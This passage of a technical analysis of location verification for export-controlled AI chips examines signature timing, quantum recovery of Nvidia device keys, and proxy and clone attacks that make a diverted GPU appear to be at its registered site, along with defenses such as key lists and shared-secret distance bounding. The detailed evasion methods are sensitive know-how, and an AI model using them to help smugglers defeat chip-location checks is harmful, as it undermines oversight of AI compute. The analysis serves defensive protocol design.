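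Signing adds no timing slack in this design because the chip signs after the last reply. Comparing two bits takes almost no time, but over the internet each bit still has to pass through the network and the host's software, whose delays can easily exceed the time saved.

One-bit replies also conflict with the rule of keeping only the fastest of many measurements. A relay could guess the answer to one round and forward the others to Shenzhen. Half the time it would guess right, and that one fast reply would be enough to pass. The operator must therefore either require every round to be on time, which is difficult on a busy network, or use longer challenges and replies. If each challenge contains 128 random bits and the chip answers with 128 fresh secret bits, nobody can realistically guess even one reply, and the operator can safely keep the fastest. Single bits make sense at short range,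 where a nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm, but the delay added by the extra bits is negligible at the scale of countries.

The method has a more serious weakness if the chip's owner is cheating. Suppose the host CPU chooses the secret bits. The owner can send a copy to a computer in Singapore, which answers all the timed rounds, and then have the chip in Shenzhen sign the transcript after the timing ends. The check passes even though nobody has stolen the device key. Cryptographers call this terrorist fraud, in which the legitimate holder of a key helps a nearby accomplice pass a distance check. To prevent it, the secret bits must stay inside the GPU until the timing ends, and the GPU must sign only the rounds it answered itself.

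### Timed pings inside a session

IAPS's implementation outline describes a third approach. The chip and the landmark server open an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol that secures most websites. During setup, they agree on a temporary session key, and the chip signs to prove its identity. The landmark server then sends about 20 pings over the connection and keeps the fastest round trip.

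The session key can authenticate a short message in microseconds, so authenticating each ping adds no slack to the timing. But the device key signs only the messages that set up the session, so it ties a ping to the chip only indirectly, through the session key.

The session key must also stay secret. The host CPU runs the protocol for most GPUs, so it would ordinarily hold this key, and the CPU's owner could copy it to a computer in Singapore. The chip in Shenzhen would sign once, perhaps slowly, to open the session, and the computer in Singapore would answer every ping.

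IAPS's rule that the CPU may relay only messages signed by the GPU would stop this. But if the GPU has to sign every ping, the timed exchange again includes signing. The session design is an improvement only if the GPU itself holds the session key and answers the pings.

Nvidia's GPUs can already do something similar. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU's firmware and the driver agree on a shared key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a common secret over a line that others can read. The driver, which runs on the host CPU, currently holds the other copy of that key. If new firmware let the landmark server take the driver's place in the exchange, the host would never need to see the key.

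Each ping must also contain a challenge, a new random number that the reply has to return. Avellar and Grunewald describe the pings as empty messages, like ordinary pings. If the right reply is predictable, a cheater in Shenzhen who has the session key can send it early, so that it reaches the landmark server just after the ping goes out.

| Design | Work done while the clock runs | What the signature covers | Slack from signing | What must stay inside the chip |
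|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature in the timed exchange | Signing the challenge | The challenge and the rest of the reply | Variation in signing time | Device key |
| Fast exchange, then signature | Combining the challenge with secret bits | All the bits sent in both directions | None | Device key and secret bits |
| Timed pings in a session | Returning the challenge under the session key | The setup of the session | None | Device key and session key |

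For a chip registered in Singapore, signing a short reply inside the timed exchange looks like the best choice. It leaves the fewest secrets to protect, and China is far enough away that the check can tolerate a few milliseconds of variation. In Gdansk, where the operator needs a reply within a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad, signing could take the whole millisecond, so one of the faster designs would be worth the extra complexity.

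### Why a relay fails while the key is secret

A relay in Singapore cannot sign for chip X, so it has to send each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. Another genuine GPU in Singapore would not help, because its signature would match a different certificate.

The round trip to Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds over straight fiber or 17.3 through a vacuum, while messages between the landmark server and a well-connected chip in Singapore take 1 to 2. If signing takes 3 milliseconds in both places, the honest reply arrives after 4 to 5 milliseconds and the relayed one after at least 29 over fiber or 20 through a vacuum, so a limit of 10 milliseconds easily separates them.

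The same calculation gives the amount of variation the operator can tolerate. Let s_min and s_max be the shortest and longest signing times of an honest chip. To pass every honest chip with a 2-millisecond connection, the operator has to accept replies up to 2 + s_max. A relay with a perfect vacuum link can answer in s_min + 17.3 at best. It can pass only if

s_min + 17.3 ≤ 2 + s_max

which means that signing times would have to vary by more than 15 milliseconds. Over fiber, they would have to vary by 24. These are generous figures for the smuggler, since they assume a perfectly straight link and equipment that adds no delay of its own.

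The other two designs stop a relay for the same reason. As long as the secret bits or the session key exist only inside the chip in Shenzhen, no correct reply can come from anywhere else. Faster equipment does not help the smuggler, who also cannot prepare replies in advance because nobody knows the next challenge. The smuggler has to get the secret to Singapore without the chip. Recovering the key makes this possible, and a nearby proxy can then reply in a millisecond or two.

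### Three ways to lose a key

A quantum computer could calculate a chip's private key from its public key. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might also be able to extract the key. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that Nvidia's confidential computing does not cover.

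The third way is to certify a false key. An attacker who obtained the private key behind Nvidia's provisioner certificate could create a new key pair and certify it as belonging to chip X. The real key would still be safe inside the chip, but a landmark server that accepts any valid certificate chain would also accept the false one. The effect on a location check would be the same as if the attacker had recovered the real key.

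| Route | Contact with the chip | Time per key | Keys needed for 10,000 diverted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer, attacking chips | None | Minutes to days for a 256-bit key in 2026 estimates, longer for 384 bits | 10,000 |
| Quantum computer, attacking the manufacturer | None | About the same for a key of the same type and size | 1 |
| Physical extraction | Every chip | Not publicly established | 10,000 |
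| Loss of the manufacturer's signing key | None | Almost none once the key is out | 1 |

Every GPU has its own key, so if the operator can challenge any chip in a cluster of 10,000, the smuggler must be able to answer for all of them. The smuggler already has the chips, so the main obstacle to physical extraction is having to repeat delicate work on 10,000 expensive GPUs. A smuggler might accept that for a handful of chips but not for a whole cluster.

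Losing the manufacturer's key would be the worst case, because an attacker could use that one key to impersonate every chip in the cluster. It is also the easiest case to guard against. Nvidia keeps the public counterpart of each fused key when it makes the certificate. If Nvidia gave landmark servers a list of these public keys, the servers could reject any other key presented for chip X, even one with a valid certificate. An attacker would then have to recover each chip's key separately. The list would need protection, because an attacker who could edit it could substitute their own keys instead.

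Revocation is a weaker remedy. If Nvidia learned that someone had stolen its provisioner key, it could revoke the key's certificate, but every honest chip certified under that key would also fail the check until Nvidia issued new certificates. An attacker with a quantum computer could derive the key from public information, possibly in another country, so Nvidia might never learn that the key had been compromised.

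### What a quantum computer would need

An elliptic-curve public key is a point on a curve, calculated as

Q = d × G

where G is a fixed starting point that everyone knows and d is the private key. Multiplying by d means adding G to itself d times under the curve's own rule for addition. There are shortcuts for calculating Q from d, but no practical method is known for an ordinary computer to find d from Q at the sizes in use. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would let a sufficiently large quantum computer do it.

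To estimate the size of that machine, researchers first count the logical qubits (error-free units) and Toffoli gates that the algorithm needs. Toffoli gates are the operations that usually account for most of its resource use. The researchers then calculate how many imperfect physical qubits it would take to build the logical qubits.

Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break a key have fallen quickly. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key for RSA, an older signature and encryption scheme, would take fewer than a million physical qubits and less than a week. In 2019 Gidney had co-written an estimate of 20 million qubits.

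Elliptic-curve keys are easier to recover. In March 2026, Ryan Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They found that recovering a 256-bit key would take at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On superconducting hardware with one error in a thousand operations, the computation would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and run in minutes. They withheld the circuits for security reasons but published a cryptographic proof that they have them.

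Another estimate from the same month is for a smaller but slower machine. Madelyn Cain and colleagues calculated in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* that a machine built from individually trapped atoms could break a 256-bit key in a few days with about 26,000 physical qubits. Nobody is publicly known to have built either machine.

Nvidia's 384-bit keys would take moderately more work to recover. Martin Roetteler and colleagues at Microsoft compared the two key sizes in 2017, using an older and less efficient version of the attack. Going from 256 to 384 bits raised the number of logical qubits from 2,330 to 3,484 (a factor of about 1.5) and the number of Toffoli gates from 126 billion to 452 billion (about 3.6). If the Google estimate scales the same way, a 384-bit key would need about 1,800 logical qubits, 320 million gates and perhaps 750,000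 physical qubits.

By this rough scaling, if the fast machine needs 20 minutes for a 256-bit key, it would need a little over an hour for one of Nvidia's. Recovering the keys of a 10,000-device cluster one after another would then take about 16 months. If the smaller atomic machine needed three days for a 256-bit key, it would take about 300 years to recover the whole cluster's keys.

The first quantum computers able to break these keys will therefore be poorly suited to hiding a large cluster chip by chip. They would be far more dangerous against a manufacturer's certificate key if it also uses elliptic curves, because breaking that one key would be enough. This makes the list of public keys more valuable, since it forces the attacker to break the chips' keys one at a time. The list only delays the attacker, because quantum computers will improve and work on recovering a chip's private key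 can start as soon as the public key is available, long before anyone moves the chip.

### Why hiding the public key does not help

Nobody currently tries to keep the chips' public keys secret, though that would be an obvious response to a quantum computer, which has to start from the public key. Nvidia runs a public web service that provides attestation certificates, and anyone using an H100 in confidential mode can fetch the chip's certificate with a standard command-line tool.

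Even if Nvidia closed both sources, the chip's own signatures would give the key away. To sign a message, ECDSA first reduces it to a number e, called a hash. The chip picks a secret one-time number k and calculates the point R = k × G. The signature consists of two numbers:

- r, the horizontal coordinate of R;
- s = (e + r × d) / k.

All the arithmetic on these numbers is modular, meaning that it wraps around at a fixed value, like hours on a clock. Multiplying the second equation by k and then by G gives

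s × R = e × G + r × Q

and therefore

Q = (s × R − e × G) / r.

Anyone who has the message and the signature knows everything on the right-hand side except R, and r usually narrows R to two points. This is because an elliptic curve is symmetrical, so two points share each horizontal coordinate, one above the axis and one below. Trying each possible point gives two candidates for the public key, or in rare cases four.

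A toy curve shows how little work this takes. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with coordinates that wrap around at 17, and let G be (5, 1). The multiples of G repeat after 19 steps. A chip with the private key 7 has the public key (0, 6). It signs a message whose hash is 5 and produces r = 7 and s = 13. The two points with horizontal coordinate 7 are (7, 6) and (7, 11), and putting them into the formula gives (10, 11) and (0, 6) as candidates for the public key. The chip then signs a second message, with hash 3, and produces r = 3 and s = 6, which gives the candidates (0, 6) and (7, 11). Only (0, 6) appears both times, so it is the public key.

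The calculation is just as easy with 384-bit numbers. One signature narrows the public key to two candidates, and a second identifies it. An attacker with only one signature could run the quantum computation on both candidates, but the owner of a diverted chip can generate as many signatures as they like. To keep the public key hidden, the GPU would have to encrypt every signature before it left the chip, including signatures for customers who aren't involved in location checks and need the public key to verify the signatures they receive.

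EdDSA, another kind of elliptic-curve signature, blocks this calculation. It mixes the public key into the hash, so nobody can compute the hash without already knowing the key. But everyone who checks an EdDSA signature still needs the public key, and if any one of them leaked it, an attacker could start the quantum computation.

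## How a nearby proxy answers for a distant chip

Suppose a smuggler has recovered chip X's device key, moved the chip to Shenzhen, and left a small computer in Singapore as a proxy, with a copy of the key and the network address registered for chip X. The proxy signs each challenge and replies within about 2 milliseconds, so it must be within 300 km of the landmark server, even if the signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The signature matches chip X's certificate, so chip X passes the check without taking part in it, while training a model in Shenzhen. The delay measurement is accurate and the signature is valid, but the operator wrongly infers that chip X is near the server. Tee and Happel describe the same trick as leaving a decoy behind to answer the challenges.

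### What the proxy has to supply

The proxy passes only if the reply depends on no secret other than the key. If the landmark server also required a response based on a second secret, or on a physical property of the chip, the smuggler would have to copy that too. Alpay and Alpay consider network timing alone vulnerable to a cooperative proxy, so they add a hardware fingerprint to their timing measurements.

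The rest of Nvidia's attestation report is not secret. The smuggler can request a genuine report from chip X in Shenzhen, copy the report's firmware and configuration records to the proxy in Singapore, and have the proxy insert each new challenge and sign the result. When the operator requires new firmware, the smuggler can install it on the real chip and copy the new records.

A smuggler who has only the device key can create a new attestation key and certify it. But the attestation key should not change while the firmware stays the same, so a landmark server that had recorded the old key would detect the change. To avoid this, the smuggler would also have to recover the original attestation key. A smuggler using a quantum computer would need a second computation to do so, while one who physically extracts the chip's fused secret may be able to derive the attestation key from it.

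The smuggler also has to keep the real chip from contacting the landmark servers. If it contacted one from Shenzhen, the operator would see the same key in use in two places. Blocking this contact is easy because all of the chip's messages go through a host computer that the smuggler controls. The smuggler can no longer use Nvidia's attestation service openly from Shenzhen, but that matters little to someone who uses the chips privately.

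Requiring the chip to get regular permission to keep working would not expose the proxy either. Under the lease system that Rajaraman and colleagues propose, the proxy could pass each check and forward the renewed permission to the chip in Shenzhen. The permission would arrive a few dozen milliseconds late, which makes no difference to a lease that lasts minutes or hours.

### The three designs against a proxy

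All three ways of combining timing with a signature fail against a proxy that holds the key.

If the protocol requires the chip to sign the challenge inside the timed exchange, the proxy signs it in the chip's place. The proxy may well be faster than the real chip, because it can sign on an ordinary processor without sending the challenge through a driver to the GPU.

In Brands and Chaum's design, each check uses new secret bits, and only the final signature connects them to chip X. The proxy can therefore choose its own bits, answer every round correctly, and sign as chip X.

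The signature is not timed, so the recovered key can stay on a computer in Shenzhen while a machine in Singapore answers the timed rounds. Programming the GPU to sign only the rounds it answered itself no longer prevents this, because a computer with the key can sign any transcript.

In the session design, the proxy opens the encrypted connection itself, signs the setup messages as chip X, and agrees on a session key with the landmark server. It then answers the timed pings with that key. Keeping the real GPU's session keys inside the GPU doesn't help, because the real GPU never takes part in the session.

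Some distance-checking protocols use the long-term key to calculate the timed replies. This stops anyone without the key from answering the timed part, but a proxy with the key can do the same calculation.

### Why better timing does not help

The IAPS report focuses on measuring position and leaves the details of proving identity to future research. The attacks it analyzes all falsify a time measurement. A proxy does not need to falsify one, so the defenses against those attacks do not affect it.

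The proxy's signals only have to cross Singapore, so vacuum-speed bounds don't help. Repeating the measurement doesn't help either, because the proxy will be just as close the next time.

A denser network of landmark servers forces the proxy to be closer to the registered site. With very precise timing and a landmark server inside the registered building, the operator could require the proxy to be in that building too. The smuggler would then have to pay for rack space there and leave equipment where an inspector might find it. But a company that claims to run thousands of GPUs in a data center can presumably rent space there for one server.

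Tighter time limits could favor the proxy. A real GPU may take several milliseconds to sign, while the proxy can answer almost immediately. If the operator reduced the limit from 10 milliseconds to 3, some correctly located GPUs would fail and the proxy would still pass. If the operator flagged suspiciously fast replies, the proxy could add a delay to match a real GPU.

A recovered key also makes a chip registry less useful. IAPS argues that with a registry, smugglers would need chips registered close to where they plan to use them, because hiding a long-distance move would require suspiciously long delays. Its example is a chip registered in Canada that an adversary wants to run in South Africa. With a recovered key, the adversary only has to rent a server in Canada.

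### One computer for thousands of chips

A proxy does not need a GPU, so one computer can answer for a whole cluster. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 chips once an hour and times 20 signed replies from each. That comes to 200,000 signatures an hour, or about 56 a second. If each signature takes a millisecond, signing would keep one processor core busy about 6% of the time. The computer can answer at thousands of network addresses and choose the right key for each.

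The operator could try to overload the proxy by challenging all 10,000 chips at once. If replies are due within 10 milliseconds and travel takes 2, a core that needs one millisecond per signature could sign only 8 replies in time. The smuggler would need about 1,250 cores, or perhaps ten large servers.

But most of the work of an ECDSA signature does not depend on the message. In the formula s = (e + r × d) / k, only e comes from the challenge. The proxy can choose many values of k in advance and calculate r and 1/k for each. When a challenge arrives, the proxy only has to compute a hash, two multiplications and an addition. If each signature then takes 5 microseconds, 16 cores could finish all 10,000 in about 3 milliseconds, so one server with a fast network connection could be enough.

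The expensive part is recovering 10,000 device keys. After that, running the proxy costs almost nothing compared with the GPUs it stands in for.

### Several landmark servers, several proxies

One proxy at the registered site can answer every landmark server, however many there are. The resulting disks will all contain the site, as they would if the chip were there. With several proxies, a smuggler can even make a chip appear to be at a place where the smuggler has no equipment.

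*Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* (Čapkun and Hubaux, 2006) describes a method that prevents a single device from faking its location within a triangle formed by at least three servers. Each server measures a distance bound to the device. The operator calculates the position that best fits the bounds, then accepts it only if it is inside the triangle and agrees with every bound to within the expected error. To pretend to be elsewhere in the triangle, a device must appear closer to at least one corner than it really is, which it cannot do by adding delay.

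The guarantee holds only against an attacker with one device. Čapkun and Hubaux point out that an attacker can defeat it with clones, which are several devices that can all authenticate as the same one. The attacker places a clone near each server, and each clone can delay its replies to imitate any greater distance from its server. Together, the clones can imitate a device anywhere in the triangle.

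For example, an operator could check a chip registered in Singapore from landmark servers in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Kuching (in Malaysian Borneo), which form a triangle around Singapore. The smuggler puts a proxy with chip X's key in each of the three cities and sets each proxy's delay as follows.

| Landmark server and proxy | Distance to Singapore | Round-trip time the proxy imitates, at fiber speed |
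|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 320 km | 3.2 ms |
| Kuching | 720 km | 7.2 ms |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 9 ms |

The three disks meet only at Singapore, so the operator gets what looks like an unusually precise location, though the smuggler has nothing there. The smuggler needs the delays because if each proxy answered in 1 millisecond, the operator would get three separate disks, each with a radius of 100 km. No single device could be in all three, so the operator would know that someone had copied the key.

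With an exclusive key, the same device must have answered all the servers, and it must be where the disks overlap:

one device h is in D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ D₃.

With a copied key, the evidence supports only a weaker statement:

some device h₁ is in D₁, some device h₂ is in D₂, and some device h₃ is in D₃.

These may be three different devices, and none of them has to be chip X or be in the overlap. Each disk still contains someone with the key, but intersecting the disks no longer locates anything.

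Čapkun and Hubaux suggest fingerprinting each device's radio signal and using tamper-resistant devices, though they note that tamper resistance has limits. They also suggest that moving the servers could prevent cloning, since the attacker would not know where to put the clones. A landmark server is hard to hide on the internet because it needs an address to exchange messages with the chip.

### Why no arrangement of challenges solves the problem

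A verifier might try to defeat separate proxies by splitting the challenge among the landmark servers. The servers would time their parts to reach the claimed location together, and the correct reply would depend on every part. A device at the claimed location could answer immediately, while a proxy near one server would have to wait for the other parts.

In 2009 Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, in *Position Based Cryptography*, proved that no protocol of this kind can work against attackers who cooperate. Their theorem concerns a set of servers, which they call verifiers, trying to confirm that a device is at a point P that they surround. It makes these assumptions:

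- Messages travel at the speed of light.
- The verifiers can communicate with each other secretly, and so can the attackers.
- There can be as many attackers as there are verifiers, and they can use cloned devices.
- None of the attackers is at P.
- An honest device at P has no secret key. Its location is its only credential.

The proof is an explicit attack that works against every possible protocol. It uses a circle around P (a sphere in three dimensions) that is small enough to leave all the verifiers outside it. An attacker sits at each point where the straight line from a verifier to P crosses the circle. Light takes time α to travel from the circle to P.

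Each attacker intercepts its own verifier's messages α before they would reach P. It forwards each message to all the other attackers and delays each copy so that every attacker, including itself, can use the message exactly 2α after the interception. This is always possible because no two points on the circle are more than 2α apart. Every attacker therefore receives every message exactly α later than a device at P would.

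Each attacker then runs a complete copy of the honest device's program with a delay of α and sends any reply the program produces to its own verifier. The reply leaves α late but travels for α less time, so it arrives exactly when an honest reply would.

If P is Singapore and the circle has a radius of 300 km, α is 1 millisecond. The landmark server in Jakarta, 900 km from Singapore, sends a message at time zero. The message would reach Singapore after 3 milliseconds, and an immediate reply would reach Jakarta after 6. The attacker on the circle intercepts the message after 2 milliseconds, and all the attackers can use it after 4. Their reply then travels 600 km to Jakarta and also arrives after 6 milliseconds. Since the timing matches in this way for every message in both directions, the servers cannot distinguish the attackers from an honest device.

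Adding a landmark server at most forces the smuggler to add another proxy. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, since the theorem holds even when the attackers have limited computing power and cannot break any codes. Chandran and colleagues also describe attacks on earlier protocols that used hidden and moving servers, in settings where the device receives the pass-or-fail result. *Position-based quantum cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2014) extends the impossibility result to quantum messages if the attackers share enough entanglement.

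The theorem does not apply to an AI chip whose key is secret, because the attack requires every attacker to run a complete copy of the honest device's program, which needs the key to sign. Chandran and colleagues mention unclonable, tamper-proof hardware containing secret information as a way around the cloning problem. If the smuggler recovers the key, the proxies can each have a copy, agree in advance on any random numbers the program needs, and carry out the attack.

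The smuggler usually has an easier task than the attackers in the theorem. *What is position-based cryptography?* describes those attackers as controlling every position except the claimed one, whereas a smuggler who has registered a chip to a data center can normally put a proxy there. The smuggler could therefore defeat even a protocol to which the theorem doesn't apply. Chandran and colleagues offer one that is secure if the attackers can store only a limited amount of data, but it proves only that some device is at P, so a proxy at P would pass.

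### Where the proxy fits among the standard frauds

Distance-bounding protocols limit how far away a device can be. Research on them traditionally considers three kinds of fraud. In distance fraud, a dishonest device acts alone to appear closer than it is, for example by replying before the challenge arrives. In mafia fraud, an outsider relays messages between the verifier and an honest device that is far away. *Security of Distance-Bounding*, by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, traces this idea to a 1976 puzzle about a player who faces two chess grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other. In terrorist fraud, the distant device's owner helps a nearby accomplice pass the distance check.

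In *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues added a fourth type of attack, in which a dishonest device passes off an honest device's replies as its own. In the basic Brands and Chaum protocol, the attacker lets a nearby honest device complete the timed rounds, blocks its final signature, and signs the same transcript with a different key. The verifier then attributes the honest device's short distance to the attacker. The researchers found attacks of this type on 10 of the 19 protocols they examined.

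Distance hijacking could matter in a data center, where thousands of honest GPUs might be close to a landmark server. A smuggler with chip X's recovered key could trick another customer's GPU in Singapore into answering the timed rounds, then sign the transcript as chip X. This is easy to prevent if the chip includes its identity in its commitment before the timing starts, because nobody can then claim the exchange for another chip. Operators who use the Brands and Chaum design should include this step, though a smuggler with a recovered key would probably find it simpler to run a proxy.

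| Fraud | Example with a chip in Shenzhen | What the defense relies on | Effect of a recovered key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | The chip sends its replies early | Unpredictable challenges | None |
| Mafia fraud | An outsider in Singapore relays challenges to an honest owner's chip | The outsider not having the key | The outsider can answer without relaying |
| Terrorist fraud | The owner gives an accomplice in Singapore enough information to pass one check | The owner being unwilling to share the key | The owner can give the accomplice the key |
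| Distance hijacking | The owner claims the timed replies of someone else's chip in Singapore | A link between the timed replies and the identity of the chip that sent them | The link still works, but a proxy can make its own replies |

A proxy with a recovered key is not committing any of these four frauds. Cremers and colleagues classify attacks that lead the verifier to an incorrect distance bound, and they define a bound as correct if the device "or his identifying key" is within it. They explain in a footnote that they identify a device by its key, so anyone else who knows the key is indistinguishable from it. When the proxy answers from Singapore, chip X's key is in Singapore, so the bound is correct by this definition.

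Their formal security proofs treat shared keys in a similar way. Dishonest parties may share keys, so a claim that one of them is nearby counts as valid if any of them is nearby. This is reasonable for studying protocols, since no exchange of messages can distinguish two devices that hold the same information and have the same capabilities. But it means a protocol can be proven secure against all the standard frauds and still accept a proxy in place of a diverted chip.

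The survey by Avoine and colleagues also lists impersonation, in which an attacker acting alone pretends to be a legitimate device. This is closer to what the proxy does. But the survey assumes that keys are too long to guess, and it generally leaves out protocols with known attacks that reveal the key. It does not analyze attackers who recover the key in another way, such as with a quantum computer or by physical extraction.

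### When sharing the key costs nothing

Defenses against terrorist fraud come closest to addressing the proxy, because they deal with an owner who wants someone else to pass the check. They make it impossible for the owner to help an accomplice without also giving away the key.

In a simplified version, the device prepares two lists of secret bits before the timing starts. In each round, the challenge determines which list the reply must come from. The second list is a copy of the first, with a bit flipped wherever the device's key has a 1. If the first list begins 0110 and the key begins 1010, the second list begins 1100.

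An accomplice who has both lists can answer every challenge, but can also compare the lists to recover the key. An accomplice who has only one list knows the answer half the time and must guess otherwise. That gives a three-in-four chance of passing each round and about a 0.3% chance of passing 20 rounds. The owner must therefore either give the accomplice the key or accept that the fraud will almost certainly fail.

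This deters an owner who has a reason to protect the key. Cremers and colleagues give two possible reasons. The accomplice could impersonate the owner later, and the key could serve as evidence of the fraud. *Symbolic analysis of terrorist fraud resistance* (Debant, Delaune and Wiedling, 2019) builds the first reason into its definition of terrorist fraud, in which the accomplice can authenticate once but gains no advantage for future attempts. That definition excludes an owner who hands over the key permanently. Avoine and colleagues describe giving away the key as a "trivial vulnerability" that no protocol can prevent.

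A smuggler's accomplice is the smuggler's own server, and its purpose is to impersonate the chip in every future check for as long as the chip is in Shenzhen. Cremers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone with a stolen smart card tries to log in from a van outside a secure building. The thief has no reason to care who else learns the card's key.

A legitimate cloud company might have reason to protect the key, since anyone with a copy could pose as its GPU and trick customers into sending confidential data. A smuggler who trains models privately has no such customers. The smuggler still runs some risk, because investigators who seized the proxy might find the key and use it as evidence. But they would first need a reason to look for a proxy, and the location check would not have given them one.

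## Replacing the broken signature with another key

Every proxy described so far needs a recovered key, so the obvious repair is to give the chip a new key that the smuggler cannot recover. Whether this works depends on how the smuggler got the old one. If they used a quantum computer, the new key can use a kind of cryptography that quantum computers don't break. If they read the old key out of the chip, they can probably read the new one too.

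### A secret shared by the chip and the landmark server

A timed reply does not need a public-key signature. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) describes a check for contactless smartcards, which are too slow to do any cryptography during the timed exchange. The check uses a secret key K that both sides hold. With chip X in place of the smartcard, it would run as follows.

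1. The landmark server sends a number N that it has never used before. The chip sends back a new number of its own, M.
2. Both sides put K, N and M into a pseudorandom function, which turns them into 2n bits that look random to anyone without K. They split the bits into two lists of n bits, called registers.
3. The landmark server sends one random bit and starts the clock. If the bit is 0, the chip immediately replies with the first bit of the first register. If it is 1, the chip replies with the first bit of the second register. The chip then erases both bits.
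4. They repeat this for the remaining positions, and the landmark server times each reply.
5. The landmark server compares the replies with its own copy of the registers. The chip passes if every reply was correct and on time.

For example, if the registers begin 1001 and 0111 and the landmark server sends 0, 1, 0, 0, the chip replies 1, 1, 0, 1. The chip sends no final signature, unlike in Brands and Chaum's protocol, because only a device with K could have known the registers.

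Suppose chip X is in Shenzhen and a relay in Singapore does not have K. If the relay forwards each bit and waits, its replies are late. Its best option is to question the chip early, sending guessed challenges before the landmark server sends the real ones. Each guess is right half the time, and the relay then has the correct reply ready. When the guess is wrong, the chip has already erased the bit the relay needs, so the relay has to guess the reply and is right half the time. Its chance of surviving one round is

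1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

and its chance of surviving all n rounds is (3/4)ⁿ. That is about 1 in 10,000 for 32 rounds and 1 in 100 million for 64. The chip's number M matters here. Without it, the relay might run the chip twice with the same N and opposite challenges, and so collect both registers.

A one-in-10,000 chance of passing by luck is too high for a large fleet. If a smuggler used relays for 10,000 diverted chips and the operator checked each one hourly, about 24 checks a day would pass by luck. With 64 rounds, fewer than one a year would. The failed attempts would also expose the relay, because an honest chip may reply late but should not reply on time with the wrong bit.

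### What a shared secret survives

A quantum computer that breaks elliptic-curve signatures does not break this protocol. Shor's algorithm works because a public key has a simple mathematical relationship to the private key. This protocol has no public key, and a good pseudorandom function has no such relationship to exploit. The best general quantum attack is a faster search through all possible keys, which would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit key.

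This holds only if K reached both sides safely. Hancke and Kuhn note that the two sides could agree on K using public-key cryptography. If the two sides used an elliptic-curve exchange, the smuggler, who owns the host computer, could record the messages and calculate K once a quantum computer was available. The manufacturer should therefore install K at the factory, or the two sides should agree on it with a method that resists quantum computers.

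The shared secret K is safe against a quantum computer only if the chip's firmware signature is also safe. Chips run new firmware if it carries the manufacturer's signature. If that signature uses RSA or elliptic curves, a quantum computer could recover the signing key, and the smuggler could then sign firmware that makes the chip reveal K.

If an attacker physically extracts K, a proxy can use it to calculate both registers and answer every round correctly. Hancke and Kuhn assume that an attacker can reach the key only through the card's radio interface, and that the card does not work with an accomplice closer to the reader. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) also excludes such accomplices, because a dishonest device can always give them its keys. The registers have to stay inside the GPU too, like the secret bits in Brands and Chaum's design.

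A shared secret also creates a risk that signatures do not have. The operator has to store a copy of K for every chip, and anyone who stole those records could impersonate the whole fleet. Keeping the keys on a central server, and sending each landmark server only the registers for one check, could limit the damage. But while anyone can check a signature, these results would convince only people who trust the operator, who could have produced the correct replies without the chip. An exporter accused of smuggling could raise this objection.

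### Why one-bit rounds make little sense over the internet

Hancke and Kuhn use single bits because a door lock has to detect differences of a few meters. Clulow and colleagues show that with longer messages, a dishonest device can guess the last bit of a challenge and start replying before that bit arrives. This saves up to two bit periods and works half the time. On a radio link that carries 300,000 bits a second, two bit periods are almost 7 microseconds, enough to make a card seem a kilometer closer. On a network connection of one gigabit a second, they are 2 nanoseconds, or 30 cm.

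The same paper warns that a cheater can skip the delays that packet headers and checksums cause. This also matters little at the scale of countries. Sending a full 1,500-byte packet at one gigabit per second takes 12 microseconds, so skipping that entire delay would gain the cheater less than 2 km.

Sending single bits doesn't save time on a wired network either, because even the smallest Ethernet packet has room for a 16-byte challenge. The main uncertainty comes from the route. *CPV*, by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, cautions that methods from wireless networks do not carry over directly, because internet delays vary randomly. It cites a study of 19 million round trips in which delay estimates could still be off by about 22 milliseconds, even when the researchers knew the distance and the two countries.

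Random delays are a particular problem for a check that requires many replies in a row to be on time. If one honest reply in a hundred is late, almost half of all 64-round checks will fail. Hancke and Kuhn let the verifier tolerate errors by accepting any run with at least k correct replies out of n. A relay then passes with probability

P = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × (3/4)ⁱ × (1/4)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i rounds out of n. Accepting 60 out of 64 raises the relay's chance from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 10,000, the same as for a strict check with 32 rounds. Over the internet, the operator can do better by allowing four late replies but no wrong ones. The relay can then forward four rounds to Shenzhen but must survive the other 60, which it has about a 1 in 30 million chance of doing.

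A simpler design avoids the problem. The landmark server sends a 128-bit challenge, and the chip replies with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with K can calculate. Nobody can realistically guess the tag, so the operator can repeat the exchange 20 times and keep the fastest reply. Clulow and colleagues object to timed MACs because a cheater with faster hardware can finish the calculation sooner. If the chip needs 20 microseconds, this could make it appear at most 3 km closer than it is. That error would be unacceptable for a smartcard, but it is too small to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore.

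### Post-quantum signatures

An operator who wants evidence that outsiders can check could keep signatures and change the algorithm. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published two signature standards meant to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both produce much larger signatures than the P-384 signatures that Nvidia's GPUs use. In the table, a higher number in the name means stronger security, and "s" and "f" mark the small and fast versions of SLH-DSA.

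| Algorithm | Signature size | 1,500-byte packets |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-384 | 96 bytes | 1 |
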